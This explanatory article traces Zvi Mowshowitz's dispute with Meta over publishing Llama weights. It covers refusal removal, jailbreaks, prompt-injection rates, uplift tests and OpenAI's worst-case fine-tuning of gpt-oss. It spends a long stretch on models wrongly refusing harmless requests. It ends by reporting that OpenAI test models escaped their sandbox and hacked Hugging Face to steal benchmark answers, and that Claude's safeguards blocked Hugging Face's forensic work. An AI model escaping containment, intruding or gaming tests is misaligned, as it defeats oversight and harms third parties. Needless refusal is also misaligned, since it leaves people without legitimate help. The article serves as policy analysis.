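# Zvi Mowshowitz's dispute with Meta and Yann LeCun over releasing the weights of Llama

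## What did Meta release, and what did Mowshowitz say about each model?

Llama is a family of large language models (programs that write text and code on request) that Meta released between February 2023 and April 2025. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, let people download the models and run them on their own machines, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept their best models on their own servers. Zvi Mowshowitz, an American writer, reviewed new versions of Llama as they appeared and argued that Meta's policy would become dangerous once the models were capable enough. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, held that wide release makes AI safer and keeps power from concentrating in a few companies.

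### Open weights and "open source"

A language model consists mostly of weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training until the model predicts text well. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and users reach the model only through the developer's service. The developer can then watch for abuse, repair faults or withdraw the model. A company that publishes the weights gives up that control over the copies other people run.

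Someone who downloads a model's weights can use it privately and without the developer's permission. They can fine-tune it (train it further on examples they choose) to teach it a skill, change its manner or undo its refusals. They can also train another model on its outputs, which is called distillation. Meta usually published the base model too, which has not yet been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests, so it has no trained refusals to undo.

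Fewer people can do all this with a larger model. In March 2023 the programmer Simon Willison ran the smallest Llama, with 7 billion weights, on his laptop. The file was about 4 gigabytes because his program stored each weight in 4 bits, or half a byte (Willison, 2023). Compressed the same way, the largest Llama of 2024, with 405 billion weights, would still take up about 200 gigabytes. In his July 2024 review, *Llama Llama-3-405B*, Mowshowitz described asking a smaller Llama how to set up that model at home. He got the incorrect answer that his graphics card might just be able to run it.

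Meta calls Llama "open source". The term has a settled meaning in software, and the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition, objected to Meta's use of it within days of Llama 2's release. The definition rules out licences that discriminate against groups of users or fields of work. According to the Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* (2023), Meta's licence does both, since it limits commercial use for some users and forbids certain purposes, including critical infrastructure. The commercial limit applies to Meta's largest rivals, since anyone whose product has more than 700 million monthly users needs a special licence. The Register noted another clause in *Metas Llama 2 is not open source* (2023), which barred developers from using Llama 2 to train other language models. Meta relaxed that clause with Llama 3.1, but the later licences added new limits. In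 *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, the Initiative objects to a restriction that excluded people in the European Union.

Meta also withheld much of what went into the models, so outsiders could run and change Llama 2 but not rebuild it. In Interconnects' *Llama 2* (2023), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert noted that Meta described its training text only as coming from "publicly available online sources". Meta also did not release the human preference data, the ratings of rival answers that it used to improve the chat versions.

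Mowshowitz insisted on the term "open weights", which describes only what Meta released, and he thought Meta was wise to keep its other secrets. He saw no reason to expect the licence's conditions to stop people, especially those abroad, from doing what they liked with the files.

### The people

Mowshowitz, a former professional Magic: The Gathering player, writes the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*, known in the field for its very long weekly accounts of AI news. Hyperdimensional's *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*, written by someone who disagrees with him on AI regulation, says he writes well over 10,000 words a week and calls him "consistently thoughtful and probing".

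Zuckerberg, who founded Facebook, made the final decision to publish Llama 2. In July 2024 he set out his reasons in a public letter, predicting that open source AI "will be safer than the alternatives" (quoted in LWN, 2024).

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his part in developing deep learning. He says in French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* (2026) that Meta's leaders debated the release of Llama 2 every week, and that he and the executive Andrew Bosworth argued hard for it until Zuckerberg agreed. He has since left Meta, and *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) lists him as executive chairman of the company AMI Labs and a professor at New York University.

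### The releases, from Llama 1 to Llama 3.1

The four releases differed in size and in the amount of training text, which is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). The rules on who could have the weights hardly changed after the first release.

| Model | Release | Weights, in billions | Training text, in tokens | Access to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 24 February 2023 | 7 to 65 | up to 1.4 trillion | approved researchers |
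| Llama 2 | 18 July 2023 | 7, 13 and 70 | 2 trillion | anyone who accepted the licence |
| Llama 3 | 18 April 2024 | 8 and 70 | 15 trillion | anyone who accepted the licence |
| Llama 3.1 | 23 July 2024 | 8, 70 and 405 | 15 trillion | anyone who accepted the licence |

**Llama 1.** Meta meant the first Llama for researchers and promised to approve them case by case. About a week later, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. CyberScoop reported in March 2023 that copies spread quickly online. Meta sent takedown requests to sites hosting the files, but they had little effect on the copies already in circulation.

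The version of the model with 13 billion weights beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion, on most benchmarks, according to the abstract of Meta's paper, reproduced in the forum post *Meta open sources LMs competitive with Chinchilla, PaLM* (2023). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, guessed that the model would be too unimpressive for anyone to use it much, according to the same post. Willison had it on his laptop about two weeks after the announcement, and developers soon built many other tools on it.

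People at Meta and elsewhere have since described the leak as the accident that began the company's open policy. Mowshowitz disputed this in his July 2024 post, writing that the leak was the "100% inevitable result" of how Meta had chosen to share the model.

**Llama 2.** Meta dropped the vetting for the second version and allowed most commercial use. Mowshowitz reviewed it more than a week after its release and rated its capability at "3.4 GPTs", on a scale based on OpenAI's version numbers, where GPT-4 scores 4. Human raters in Meta's own tests had put Llama 2 about level with GPT-3.5. He treated that result as an upper limit because Meta had an interest in it, then subtracted 0.1 because the model was weaker at programming.

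Lambert, who had early access to Meta's paper, was far more enthusiastic than Mowshowitz, but he also wrote in Interconnects that the chat model was level with ChatGPT except in coding, and well behind GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. The two writers disagreed about what the release meant. Lambert saw it as a great advance for open research and a setback for the closed companies. Mowshowitz granted that Llama 2 was now the best open model for its intended purposes and said he was not especially worried by it. But he was troubled that each release strengthened the habit of publishing weights and brought Meta closer to a model that it ought to keep to itself.

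**Llama 3.** Meta trained Llama 3 on more than seven times as much text as Llama 2. It released two models, with 8 and 70 billion weights, and said they were the best of their size. Mowshowitz reviewed them later in April 2024, in a post that also covered Zuckerberg's interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. His review was mostly favourable, and he expected the two models to become the standard starting point for people who fine-tune open models. But he found some of the benchmark scores suspiciously high and worried that, with so much training text, test questions had slipped into it.

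Mowshowitz called publishing these models a reasonable and ordinary business decision, and said he cared about it only for what it implied about later releases. Meta had already announced one, a model with more than 400 billion weights that was still in training. Its early scores were close to those of Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model. Most of the review's argument about open weights concerned this larger model.

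**Llama 3.1** came out three months later, with 405 billion weights. Meta reported training it with up to 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. That is close to the estimate from a common rule of thumb, which is that training takes about six operations per weight per token (6 × 405 billion weights × 15 trillion tokens = 3.6 × 10²⁵). Mowshowitz judged the computing power similar to that used to train the leading closed models already on the market.

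Zuckerberg said that open models were now competitive with closed ones, and LeCun said that "performance is on par with the best closed models". In a review published about 24 July, Mowshowitz excused these claims as corporate hype that was closer to the truth than before. His preliminary view was that the model was not as good as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that someone who only wanted a chatbot had little reason to choose it.

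The evidence Mowshowitz cited is stronger for GPT-4o than for Claude. In Meta's comparisons, where people chose between two answers, GPT-4o clearly beat the new Llama but Claude did not, and Claude lost to Llama on ordinary English questions. On ZeroEval, an outside benchmark, Llama came second, only slightly behind Claude. Mowshowitz contrasted these results with user reports, which were consistent but, as he admitted, remarkably few. Some users saw only a small improvement over the 70-billion-parameter version, and he too suspected that the smaller model would be good enough for many practical purposes.

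Mowshowitz expected developers to use the large model mainly to distil it, generate training text or evaluate other models. He wrote that its effective purpose was "to help those behind in AI build AIs". He also listed reasons to run it directly, which were to keep data private, avoid depending on a supplier, work with the base model, or do things that OpenAI and Anthropic forbid. Few could afford to run it, however. One user he quoted joked that Meta's promised savings over GPT-4o required millions of dollars in hardware, a full-time engineering team and dozens of simultaneous users around the clock.

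### What Mowshowitz wanted

Mowshowitz is known as an opponent of open models, but he wrote of Llama 3.1, "I am fine with this release." He classed it as a "4-level model", his label for a model about as capable as GPT-4, and he regarded such models as essentially safe with or without safeguards. He expected its direct effect to be positive, with minor harms such as spam. His one reservation was that it might help developers, including America's rivals, build later models.

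He also denied that he wanted to do away with open models. In his letter, Zuckerberg had offered a choice between a world of open models and a world with none, and Mowshowitz called the second a "fever dream". He thought the dispute was about whether to set an upper bound on how capable an open model may be at a given time, or whether open models should have to obey ordinary safety regulations. Such a bound could rise as the world adapts, and he put no number on it in that post. Mowshowitz would have called the whole release good for the world if Zuckerberg had accepted a limit and only wanted it set further out. He was dismayed that Zuckerberg now seemed to accept none.

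SB 1047, a bill then before the California legislature, gives some idea of what Mowshowitz would have accepted in practice. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 2.6 times what Meta had used to train Llama 3.1, so it would not have covered any Llama model released by then. For larger models, the bill went well beyond a simple safety check. As Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* (2024) explained, it could have required Meta to vouch for versions of its models that strangers had altered, and the only way to comply might have been to withhold the weights. Mowshowitz answered that if the bill stopped such a release, that was a sign the release was a mistake. His position left existing open models alone, but it could have amounted to a ban on more capable ones until somebody found a way to make them safe for anyone to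 have. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

Mowshowitz did most of the arguing in his dispute with Meta. He wrote at length about Zuckerberg and LeCun, but in his Llama 3.1 review he quoted no reply from either man to his objections. On SB 1047, by contrast, an opponent answered him by name in the rebuttal on Hyperdimensional.

Mowshowitz's best-known criticism of LeCun is in *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation* (Mowshowitz, 2023), where he copied out and commented on an April 2023 argument between LeCun and Yudkowsky. LeCun thought it irresponsible to describe smarter-than-human AI as a threat to humanity's existence, and he pointed to corporate law as a way people already keep powerful entities in check. Mowshowitz called this "Obvious Nonsense", cited the East India Company, which had raised armies and come to rule a large share of the world's population,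 and accused LeCun of arguing in bad faith. A reader objected that LeCun had not said the threat was zero. Mowshowitz replied that he had seen LeCun express that view many times, but he edited the line. He ended the post by promising not to cover LeCun again unless LeCun changed his views or LeCun's actions came to matter far more. Mowshowitz's review of Llama 3.1 deals mainly with Zuckerberg.

That review does include one answer from inside Meta, from Joshua Saxe to Jeffrey Ladish of the research group Palisade. Ladish had asked whether the release was good for the world and warned that nobody could undo it. Saxe wrote that he respected the concern and referred him to the security tests Meta had published with the model.

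## Do safeguards survive once the weights are public?

A developer can try to stop a language model from helping with harm by training it to refuse certain requests and by adding outside filters that check the requests and the answers. Mowshowitz argues that neither safeguard lasts once the weights are public. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model and leave the filters off, and some people will want to. The developer cannot fix or recall their copies. He concludes that a release is as dangerous as the worst thing the model could do without safeguards.

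Researchers have removed the refusals from many open models at little cost, and altered versions are easy to find online. Closed models can be jailbroken, which means prompted in a way that gets them to answer what they normally refuse, and Mowshowitz granted in April 2024 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could not prevent this either. But Ladish, in the exchange with Saxe that Mowshowitz quoted, pointed out that OpenAI can shut down a version of GPT-4o that a customer has trained for harmful purposes, while Meta cannot do that with Llama. Ladish also said that most real attacks he knew of had used GPT-4, because attackers usually want the better model. He thought Llama 3.1 might be the first open model they preferred.

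Zuckerberg's comparison of Llama with Linux relies on the familiar idea that open software gets fixed because many people can inspect it and find its flaws. In his Llama 2 review, Mowshowitz argued that this fails when users want the flaw. People who run a web server will gladly fix a security hole because it harms them, but someone who wants forbidden advice will keep the version of the model that gives it. The argument applies only to flaws that users want. Mowshowitz applied it too broadly when he described a reported leak of personal information as a bug that open release prevents anyone from fixing, since users who disliked the leak could have switched to a corrected model.

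His conclusion sets an upper limit on the danger, which can be low. Mowshowitz accepted Llama 3.1 on those grounds, but he did not think Meta's tests had shown it to be safe.

### The dispute over false refusals

People who want to remove a model's refusals don't necessarily mean harm, since a cautious model also refuses innocent requests. Meta calls these false refusals, and there was a small, separate dispute over how often Llama 2 made them.

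In its Llama 2 paper, Meta measured how often the model refused harmless prompts. On the ordinary helpfulness test set, it wrongly refused about 0.05% of the time. On 210 borderline prompts that Meta wrote to look dangerous but be harmless, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe, the rate was "much larger". The main text gives no number and refers readers to a chart in the appendix. Meta acknowledged that the model had trouble with harmless prompts containing words like "bomb", and that the rate rose on both sets as Meta added safety training.

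Mowshowitz called the 0.05% figure absurd. He wrote that two people could not agree that often on which requests are harmful, and that language models are much worse at judging this than people. He took some of his evidence from Meta's appendix, where the model declined to say what a dessert called "sex in a pan" tastes like. He also reproduced a user's report that Llama 2 had refused to speak Arabic. But he warned that these were the worst examples people online had found in more than a week, and that some of them might come from a flawed service built by another company.

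A commenter correctly replied that Meta had claimed the low rate only for the helpfulness set, where it is plausible. If one ordinary prompt in 200 sounds sensitive and the model wrongly refuses a tenth of those, the overall rate is 0.05%, even though people who ask about sensitive subjects are often refused. Mowshowitz misread what the figure covered, but he was right that it revealed little about such users, and Meta's borderline test supports him. Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, in *ghost attention chat trick*, described the same chart as showing a "crazy increase in model refusal", though it also found such caution unsurprising in a very large company.

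Later measurements also depend heavily on the prompts. In *FalseReject* (2025), the largest Llama 3.1 model refused between 5.3% and 42.5% of prompts, depending on which of five collections meant to catch needless refusals was used. Meta's own *CyberSecEval 2* (2024) found that Code Llama 70B, a programming model built from Llama 2, refused 70% of borderline questions about computer security, while several other models refused fewer than 15%. Meta does seem to have reduced needless refusals over time. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), which asked models to answer as people of various social groups, found far fewer in later Llama models than in earlier ones.

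According to another comment on the Llama 2 review, frequent false refusals would send harmless users to "uncensored" versions of the model, which were already easy to get. Overly strict training could then make open models less safe overall. This strengthens Mowshowitz's second step, because even users without bad intentions would want models without refusals.

### What Meta tested

Before releasing Llama 2, Meta had more than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and law, try to make it misbehave. They used hypothetical questions, misspelled requests and long conversations, and Meta trained the model further on what they found. On the smallest model, successful attacks per tester per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45.

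Mowshowitz accepted this as progress but objected that the testers seemed to have attacked the model only by typing prompts. Such a test is realistic for GPT-4 or Claude 2, because their users can do little else. But anyone with a copy of Llama 2 can retrain it, and testing with prompts alone reveals little about what they could make the model do.

As Mowshowitz read the April 2024 documentation for Llama 3, Meta now treated safety as a property of each deployment, which the company offering the product secures through its own choices and filters. He thought this might work for Meta's own apps and for developers who wanted to behave well. For people who did not, he assumed Meta could only hope that the model at full strength was not very dangerous, which he conceded might be true.

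With Llama 3.1, Meta published tests of uplift, which is how much a model adds to a person's ability to do harm beyond what their existing tools allow. It reported "insignificant uplift" for cyberattacks and no significant uplift for chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz said he would count such results only in part, and only if the testers had a version without safeguards. Ideally, he said, they would also have been able to fine-tune the model and connect it to other software, as anyone with the weights could.

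Meta describes both studies in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). In the first, 62 employees, half of them experts in attacking computer systems, tried to break into practice machines. They spent an hour using only the internet, then an hour on a different machine using both the internet and the 405-billion-parameter Llama.

In *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), novices completed 22% more phases of the attack with Llama's help and took about nine minutes less per phase, while experts completed 6% fewer phases. Neither difference was statistically significant, and no novice completed a whole attack. But results varied so much between people that the study could have detected only a large effect. Everyone also used Llama in the second hour, after an hour's practice and when some were short of time. The study is good evidence against a large benefit but only weak evidence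 against a modest one.

The other study gave teams of two people six hours to plan a fictitious chemical or biological attack. Some teams had no relevant training and others had a moderate amount. The control teams used the internet, while the rest also had Llama, connected to web search, a library of scientific papers and tools for running code. Specialists scored the plans for accuracy, detail and likelihood of success, and found no significant advantage for the teams with Llama. Meta concluded that releasing the models carried a low risk of this kind. The study met part of Mowshowitz's demand by giving the model useful tools. But Meta's account omits the number of teams, their scores, and whether the Llama they used would still refuse requests.

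Small groups were a common weakness of early uplift research. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a RAND Corporation experiment on planning biological attacks that had only 15 teams and tested models from the summer of 2023. The experiment found no significant difference. The same paper faults the early studies for lacking clear criteria for how much uplift should count.

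Mowshowitz also quoted two less reassuring numbers from Meta's paper. The largest Llama 3.1 complied with 10.4% of prompts asking it to run malicious code, and 21.7% of prompt injections succeeded against it. A prompt injection is text that overrides the instructions a model is supposed to follow, such as a command hidden in an email it is summarising. Both figures mainly concern companies that build products on Llama, which can add filters. Meta published several with the model, including Llama Guard 3, which cut unsafe answers in English by 86% but roughly doubled false refusals. Mowshowitz observed that such filters help people who want them, but that nobody can make other people use them. The 10.4% figure is also uncertain, because Wan and colleagues put the rate at 1%, and neither paper explains the difference.

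*CYBERSECEVAL 3*, which Saxe co-wrote and cited in his reply to Ladish, answers part of Mowshowitz's objection. According to its appendix, the volunteers in the hacking study used an "unmoderated" Llama, although the word might mean only that Meta had switched off the outside filters. The phishing test is clearer, because Wan and colleagues used "helpful-only" versions of Llama so that safety training would not hide what the model could do. Human graders rated Llama's attempts to trick a simulated victim slightly below GPT-4 Turbo's.

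The paper does not answer the rest of the objection. Its testers also let Llama attack a computer on its own. Every attempt to exploit a weakness failed, but the testers had not fine-tuned the model for the task or given it more elaborate software. Wan and colleagues acknowledged that a skilled attacker who did so might succeed. They cited work in which better software had raised scores on an earlier version of their benchmark by up to twenty times. Saxe's reply did not address Ladish's warning that the release was permanent.

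### OpenAI's worst-case test

Mowshowitz has since strengthened the claim. A heading in his *AI #179 Part 2* (2026) reads "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This". He added that people could disagree about how capable a model must be before this matters, and conceded that the level had turned out higher than he expected.

OpenAI ran something close to the test Mowshowitz wanted from Meta before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could. They wrote that developers of recent open models, including Meta, had estimated harm from how often a model refused unsafe prompts, and that this method had "one key flaw" because it measured only the released version. Mowshowitz had made the same criticism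 of Llama 2 two years earlier, though it fits Meta's refusal tests better than its uplift studies.

The OpenAI team imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a seven-figure computing budget, who could train an existing model further but could not build one like it from scratch. They made a version that almost never refused and kept its general abilities. They then trained versions for biology, giving them a web browser, and others for hacking.

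Testing a model as released can greatly understate what an altered version can do. On a set of long questions about creating biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. On other biology tests, such as finding errors in laboratory procedures, the altered version still fell short of the experts.

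OpenAI also compared the altered model with o3, a closed model it had already judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, "High" means a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lost on the others. In tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and slightly better than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open model. Training the model for hacking improved it little, and without hints it could not break into any of the simulated networks. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers agreed that even the altered model did not reach "High".

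A developer can estimate what a model will do without its safeguards before publishing the weights. OpenAI assumed that the safeguards would fail, rather than trying to make them last, and asked whether the result was tolerable. On Mowshowitz's argument, that is what a developer should ask. The answer is limited because Wallace and colleagues used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and because people will keep finding better ways to use a model long after its release.

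They also compared gpt-oss with other open models, because a release adds little danger if something equally capable is already available. OpenAI judged this added danger, or marginal risk, to be small. But Wallace and colleagues warned against relying on marginal risk alone, because a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any one of them seeming to matter. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, still uses the comparison, calling that model's contribution to biological weapons capability "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline". Each open release can raise that baseline for the next developer, and withdrawing a model cannot lower it again.

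### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

If refusals do not last, a developer might keep the model from learning the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They searched the training text for terms associated with dangerous biology. Their strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two such terms, about 8% of the main collection. A milder filter used a second program, during the last phase of training, to keep harmless documents that the search had flagged. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

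The filtered models did poorly on questions about the excluded biology but did as well as before on everything else. When the researchers tried to teach the missing knowledge back, the models resisted up to 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights) of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier safeguards, which developers had added after the main training, had failed within a few hundred steps.

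This is the best evidence against Mowshowitz's claim that "nothing can fix this", and it is compatible with his principle that a model is as dangerous as its most dangerous ability. If that is true, a developer who removes the ability makes the model safer, even if someone later removes its refusals. But the protection is incomplete. The filtered models could use the missing information when O'Brien and colleagues put it into the prompt, as a web search would. A second kind of safeguard helped against that, but nothing they tried withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied information.

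Filtering may also be harder to apply to large models. The test models were small and performed well below the best models of their size, and the researchers used harmless proxy questions to measure dangerous knowledge. OpenAI had tried a weaker form of filtering on gpt-oss, removing some hazardous text and cutting several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without that cut, and found similar scores in biology. The two models differ in other ways, but the result suggests that removing only part of the material is not enough.

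Filtering training data suits biology because much of the danger lies in specific facts. Hacking depends more on general skill at programming and long tasks, which developers want their models to have. In 2026 Mowshowitz expected open models to match Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, within about a year. He saw no way to make them safe at that level, so he thought the remaining options were to fix vulnerable software in time or live with the damage. Filtering also has to happen before training, so it can't help with models whose weights are already public.

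## Does publishing weights make the world safer, as Zuckerberg argued?

Publishing weights could make the world safer even if nobody can make the safeguards last, provided that wide access prevents more harm than it causes. Zuckerberg argued that wide access would do so in his July 2024 letter, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". He separated unintentional harms, such as bad health advice, from deliberate ones, and discussed individuals and small groups separately from hostile states. Mowshowitz answered him point by point in the Llama 3.1 review, though he thought both sides were repeating themselves and told readers they could skip his reply.

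### Scrutiny and the Linux comparison

On unintentional harm, Zuckerberg wrote that open models should be "significantly safer" because many people can examine them, as they can with Linux, the free operating system behind much of the internet.

Mowshowitz granted that scrutiny is an advantage, but he repeated his earlier objection that it works only when users want the fault fixed. He added that there is usually time to repair a fault in Linux, but he did not expect this to be true of much more capable AI. He also argued that harm can arise even when nobody intends it or makes an obvious mistake. If companies feel pressure to hand decisions to AI because their rivals do, they may all lose control even if each acts sensibly.

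Weights are also much harder to inspect than source code. Nobody can read billions of numbers line by line, as a programmer can read Linux, so outsiders find a model's faults mainly by running it. They can run closed models too, but having the weights also lets them modify the model. Ladish's group, Palisade, found that it could strip the safety training from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 in minutes for 50 cents. Outside scrutiny exposed that weakness, as Zuckerberg would have predicted, but Meta could not fix it with an update.

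### Attackers and defenders

Zuckerberg accepted that individuals might one day use AI to devise new kinds of harm. He thought the best protection was for everyone to have similar models, because governments and large institutions could run them on far more computing power and keep small bad actors in check. He wrote that Meta already protects its social networks this way.

Mowshowitz replied that Meta can protect its networks because it has better tools than its attackers. Zuckerberg's own account supports this, since he described Meta's "more robust" systems stopping people who often used smaller ones. Publishing the best models would give up part of that advantage. Defenders would still have more computing power, but Mowshowitz saw no reason to assume this would decide the outcome. He added that many threats have no obvious defender in a position like Meta's on Facebook.

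The answer probably depends on the kind of harm. A software company with a capable model can search its own code for vulnerabilities and send one fix to all its customers, and more computing power lets it search further. Biology is less favourable to defenders. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worried in July 2026 that AI might let people quickly turn viruses into weapons with widely available materials, while defending against them would take years even in the best case. He wanted developers to test for such an imbalance before release. Computing power might help design a vaccine faster, but people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute it.

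### Theft and publication

Zuckerberg also argued that closing models would not keep them from China. He wrote that America's adversaries are good at espionage and that a model that fits on a thumb drive is fairly easy to steal. In his view, if all models were closed, a few large companies and those adversaries would have the best ones, while universities and small businesses would go without.

Mowshowitz agreed that security at the AI companies was "woefully inadequate", but he thought they should improve it. He argued that if secrets were impossible to keep, that would be a reason to prevent anyone from building dangerous models, since any such model would reach America's enemies.

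Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher whom Mowshowitz quoted, thought releasing Llama 3.1 was beneficial but rejected this argument for it. He wrote that a thief exploits a stolen model in secret, whereas publication spreads it worldwide, including to dangerous people who could never have stolen it. He also thought companies could protect weights more easily than code or research ideas, because a file of hundreds of gigabytes is hard to move unnoticed. A large thumb drive can hold such a file, as Zuckerberg said, but a thief still has to get the file out of a guarded system. Even if China could steal every model, publication would also give the models to everyone who couldn't steal them.

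### What did Chinese developers gain from Llama?

Mowshowitz feared that Llama 3.1's largest effect would be to help America's rivals. The best-known Chinese use of Llama involves an earlier and much smaller model, with 13 billion weights. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the army's Academy of Military Science, had used it to build ChatBIT, a military assistant meant to help gather intelligence and inform decisions. Meta said its rules forbade this use, and that one outdated American model was irrelevant given China's own spending on AI.

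The report confirmed Mowshowitz's view that the licence would not stop people abroad. But it is weak evidence that China's military gained much, because the researchers had trained ChatBIT on only about 100,000 military dialogues and Reuters could not confirm what the model could do.

Chinese companies also borrowed Llama's architecture (the arrangement of calculations inside the model). The start-up 01.AI used it for its Yi models in 2023 but trained its own weights, and DeepSeek largely followed it in its first large language model. Meta had described the design in its research papers, so keeping the weights private would not have kept the architecture secret. By January 2025 DeepSeek was publishing improved versions of Llama itself, trained on the outputs of its own R1 model.

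By July 2026 China dominated open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). The following month, Zuckerberg acknowledged that foreign developers had several advantages, which he attributed to the extra restrictions on training data that American companies face. China's lead shows that its developers no longer depended on Llama, but nobody knows how much Llama had helped them earlier. Arthur Breitman, another critic of Zuckerberg whom Mowshowitz quoted, had no doubt that China could produce a model like Llama 3.1 on its own.

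China's success is clearer evidence against the 2024 letter's forecast that an open American ecosystem would give the United States and its allies a lasting lead. Mowshowitz had called the idea of staying ahead by giving away one's best models "Obvious Nonsense". He was right that openness would not secure the lead, but there is little evidence for his fear that Llama would give China an important boost.

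### What the letter left out

Mowshowitz complained that Zuckerberg had avoided the main objections, including loss of control over AI, races between developers, and the difficulty of reversing a mistake once the weights are public. He also wrote that Zuckerberg did not mention catastrophic risk, even to deny it.

That last charge is wrong. Zuckerberg's category of unintentional harm included "most of the truly catastrophic science fiction scenarios for humanity", and he offered public scrutiny as the remedy. But he did not explain how scrutiny would help if people lost control of a model before anyone found the fault. He also did not discuss races or irreversible mistakes, so most of the complaint stands.

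Mowshowitz is also mostly right that Zuckerberg offered a false choice between open models and none. But for someone who wants the most capable models to be open, a strict enough limit would have much the same effect as a ban.

### Power, privacy and marginal risk

The strongest argument against Mowshowitz's position is that closed models concentrate power. The owner of a closed model decides who may use it and for what, and can change those terms later. If AI becomes as powerful as Mowshowitz expects, a few companies or governments could gain enormous influence over everyone else. This worry grows as models become more capable, so it remains even if misuse also becomes more dangerous. Some of Meta's opponents share this worry. The campaign group Fight for the Future (2026), which says it has worked to destroy Meta's business model, supported Zuckerberg's defence of open AI because it feared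 a future controlled by oligarchs.

Mowshowitz answered in 2026 that publishing dangerous models would eventually leave people less free. He argued that a government that could not recall the weights might have to monitor what everyone did with their computers, which he thought would be more intrusive than withholding the weights. This is a reasonable warning about how governments might react, but it does not address who should restrain the companies that keep the weights.

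Open models also offer privacy, which Mowshowitz counted among the reasons to run Llama, and they let researchers work without a developer's permission. For research, he endorsed a suggestion to let selected people examine a model's inner workings without putting the weights online. That would serve many safety researchers, though the developer would still choose who got access.

Another answer is that a release may add little danger beyond what already exists, so its marginal risk may be small. Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that the baseline should be what someone could quickly find through a search engine. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues had developed the idea earlier that year in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They asked researchers to identify a specific threat, describe the existing risk and defences, and then measure the risk that open models add and how hard it is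 to defend against. They found that most research at the time was too limited to establish the marginal risk.

Mowshowitz was concerned about later models, for which evidence from actual misuse would come only after a release that nobody could undo. The comparison supports Meta's case when a stronger Chinese model is already public, since a weaker Llama would then add little risk, but it doesn't justify being the first developer to publish a model with a dangerous new ability.

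### The companies' letter of July 2026

The argument returned in July 2026 after the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open model that approached the performance of the best American ones. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), its release prompted a campaign by American technology companies. On 24 July they published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), which urged policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely. In *Open letters about AI development* (2026), Willison counted 235 signatories. Meta signed, as did Google and OpenAI, which keep their strongest models closed.

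The companies conceded that weights carry "real and distinct risks" because the developer loses control of them and altered versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They also repeated the comparison with open-source software.

Mowshowitz called the letter a list of platitudes that its signatories could endorse without giving anything up. He thought companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft wanted free models because these would increase demand for their own products, which they had no plans to give away. That motive is a good reason to distrust their enthusiasm, but it does not rebut their argument about single points of failure.

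Anthropic refused to sign. Amodei wrote that his company had never sought to ban open weights, and called for limits on chip exports, action against large-scale distillation, and safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Mowshowitz thought this entirely reasonable and said the companies were fighting a ban that nobody had proposed. But he also said the White House had been considering a ban on Chinese open models. A testing rule could also have an effect similar to a ban if open models kept failing.

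### The Hugging Face break-in

Both sides also had a new incident to argue over. On 16 July Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share open models, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI then said the agent was its own. The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*.

OpenAI had been testing some of its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Willison described how the models escaped from the isolated test system and attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, they uploaded a dataset rigged to run commands, collected login details and reached the company's main database.

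Hugging Face first tried to investigate with Anthropic's Claude models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open model, on its own computers. The Record reported that the logs held more than 17,000 events, and quoted Hugging Face's complaint that the attacker "was bound by no usage policy".

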